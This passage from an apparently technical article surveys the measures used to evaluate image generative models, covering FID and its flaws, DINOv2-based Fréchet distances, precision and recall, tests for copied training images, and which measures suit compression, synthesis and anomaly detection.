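Stein and colleagues compared their ratings with 17 automatic measures. Outside CIFAR-10, none of the common measures computed on Inception features correlated strongly with human error rate. FID often gave GANs better scores than diffusion models whose pictures fooled more people, and differences in variety did not explain the mismatch.

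The features seem to be the main cause. They come from Inception-v3, which learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Stein and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture affected FID and found that they were mostly outside the face in portraits and often a single object in bedrooms. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work that found FID misleading on faces because it depended on how well the generated pictures matched the mix of ImageNet classes.

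Researchers can also optimise FID directly. Yang and colleagues kept running averages of the feature statistics over many batches, which gives a stable estimate of FID at each training step. One generator reached an FID of 0.72, while 50,000 real validation photographs got 1.68. When they deliberately over-optimised another generator, it still had an FID of 2.09, but its pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours.

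The validation photographs have a worse FID than the 50,000 training photographs in the test by Vashist and colleagues, although both sets are real. The two groups may have processed the images differently, but we would also expect this gap from a measure that uses the training set as its reference, because such a measure favours copies of the training images.

Small differences in FID may also be due to chance. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same model 25 times with different random seeds and evaluated each copy ten times. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining changed FID about three times as much as drawing new samples from one trained model, so an error bar based on resampling misses most of the variation. They recommend treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient because 1.3% is the standard deviation of a single run,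 so two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than this about half the time.

### Fréchet distances on other features

The Fréchet distance agreed much better with human error rates when Stein and colleagues replaced Inception's features with those of DINOv2, which was trained on a large, varied set of photographs without class labels. *GICDM* (2026), which proposes a correction for measures based on distances between images, tested other measures and found significant correlations with human ratings on DINOv2 features and almost none on Inception features. On faces, however, it found no correlations worth reporting, whichever features it used.

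The choice of features can greatly change how far apart two models score. In the comparison by Vashist and colleagues, the GAN StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92, but their DINOv2 distances are 318 and 109. Like FID, the DINOv2 distance still reduces each set of images to a mean and a covariance, and gives one number for both realism and variety.

It can also become a training target. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on DINOv2 features, its DINOv2 distance fell by almost four fifths, while its FID rose from 3.31 to 4.89. They therefore propose averaging over K encoders:

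FDr^K = (1/K) Σᵢ FDᵢ(generated, training) / FDᵢ(validation, training).

Real validation images score exactly 1. With six encoders, their best generator scored 1.89, so this measure, unlike FID, ranks real photographs above generated images, as the voters did. As a useful precaution, *AdvFD* (2026) also reports a separate average over only the encoders that were not used in training. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) notes that the DINOv2 distance is also less independent when the generator works in a space built on DINOv2 features.

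*WaiT for the Signal* (2026) compared two other Fréchet-type distances with about 1.13 million human judgements and found correlations of about 0.7. People were judging 116 groups of distorted photographs, so the correlations show that the distances reflect visible damage, but not that they rank generators correctly.

### Precision and recall

Precision measures realism, and recall measures variety. The usual version draws a ball around each real image in feature space that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images.

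Naeem, Oh and colleagues showed in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) that these measures can fail to recognise two identical distributions and are sensitive to outliers. The ball around an isolated real image is huge, so almost any generated image nearby falls inside it. They proposed density, which counts how many balls around real images contain each generated image, and coverage, the share of those balls that contain at least one generated image.

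Precision and recall values mean little without a baseline. When Vashist and colleagues compared real ImageNet images with other real ones, both were only about 0.5 with k = 1, where k is the number of nearest neighbors used. Precision also depends on k. For a recent generator, it rose from 0.52 to 0.78 when k changed from 1 to 3.

They also visibly damaged 5,000 photographs by adding noise to their latent codes, and precision stayed at 1.00 throughout. This test is harder on precision than ordinary use, because the reference set contained the undamaged original of every picture, at the centre of its own ball. Their alternative, Chamfer distance, rose steadily with the damage. It averages the distance from each generated image to the nearest real one and, separately, from each real image to the nearest generated one. But a copy of a reference image has a distance of zero, so this measure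 also rewards copying.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data with known answers. Every measure failed many of the checks. For example, none detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. They conclude that these measures may help compare models but can't establish that a model is good in absolute terms.

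### Tests for copying

Alaa and colleagues test each generated image separately, so users can discard the bad ones. In their authenticity test, a generated image counts as a copy if it is closer to some training image than any other training image is.

Stein and colleagues checked this test by replacing the training set with held-out images, which the models could not have copied. The results hardly changed, so the test must have been responding mainly to something other than copying, probably realism. Two other automatic measures of memorisation were also unreliable.

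They recommend searching directly for copied training images instead. For each generated picture, the search finds the closest training image in pixel distance, then compares that distance with the distances to other nearby training images, because a plain picture can be close to many images without being a copy. The search takes tuning and manual checking. It found exact copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models, but no conclusive pixel-level copies on the three larger datasets. Pixel distances miss shifted copies, so it makes sense to search in feature space too. Neither search would reliably catch a picture assembled from parts of several training images.

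### Four models compared

The table gives the results we would expect from four models of the same photographs. The first is a lookup table of 50,000 training images with invisible noise added. The second is the mixture that produces static 99% of the time and good pictures otherwise. The third draws the right kinds of scene but blurs all fine detail, and the fourth is a good model.

| Measure | Lookup table | Noise mixture | Blurry model | Good model |
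|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per dimension on test images | Terrible | Good | Poor | Good |
| FID or DINOv2 distance | Good | Terrible | Poor | Good |
| Precision | Good | Terrible | Possibly good | Good |
| Recall | Good | Possibly good | Uncertain | Good |
| Search for copies | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Human raters | Good | Terrible | Poor | Good |

Bits per dimension and a Fréchet distance together are enough to detect all three bad models, but not the memorising mixture, which has a good test score and produces realistic, varied pictures. Only the search for copies would detect that. For the blurry model, both numbers indicate a problem, but you would have to look at a few samples to see that the problem is blur.

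### Choosing measures by purpose

For compression, the main result should be actual file size in bits per dimension, including headers and any per-image data. Developers should also report encoding and decoding times and the hardware used, and confirm that other devices recover every pixel exactly.

For image synthesis, the best evidence is a blind test in which human raters compare real photographs with samples generated at the same guidance and temperature as in the finished product. Between such studies, Fréchet distances computed with several encoders are useful, provided that none of those encoders was used in training and the paper also reports the distance for real held-out images. A measure of coverage and a search for copied training images help catch problems that raters can't see. Claims about small gains need several training runs. Bits per dimension is optional here, though the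 held-out loss remains useful for monitoring training.

For anomaly detection, average bits per dimension is the wrong test, because a model trained on images of animals and vehicles can give images of house numbers a better score than its own test images. Developers should measure detection directly on several kinds of anomaly, including subtle ones, since the correction for image complexity worked much better for detecting house numbers than for detecting images that resemble the training data. The false-alarm rate also matters. If one input in 1,000 is anomalous, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs will raise about 50 false alarms for every real anomaly.
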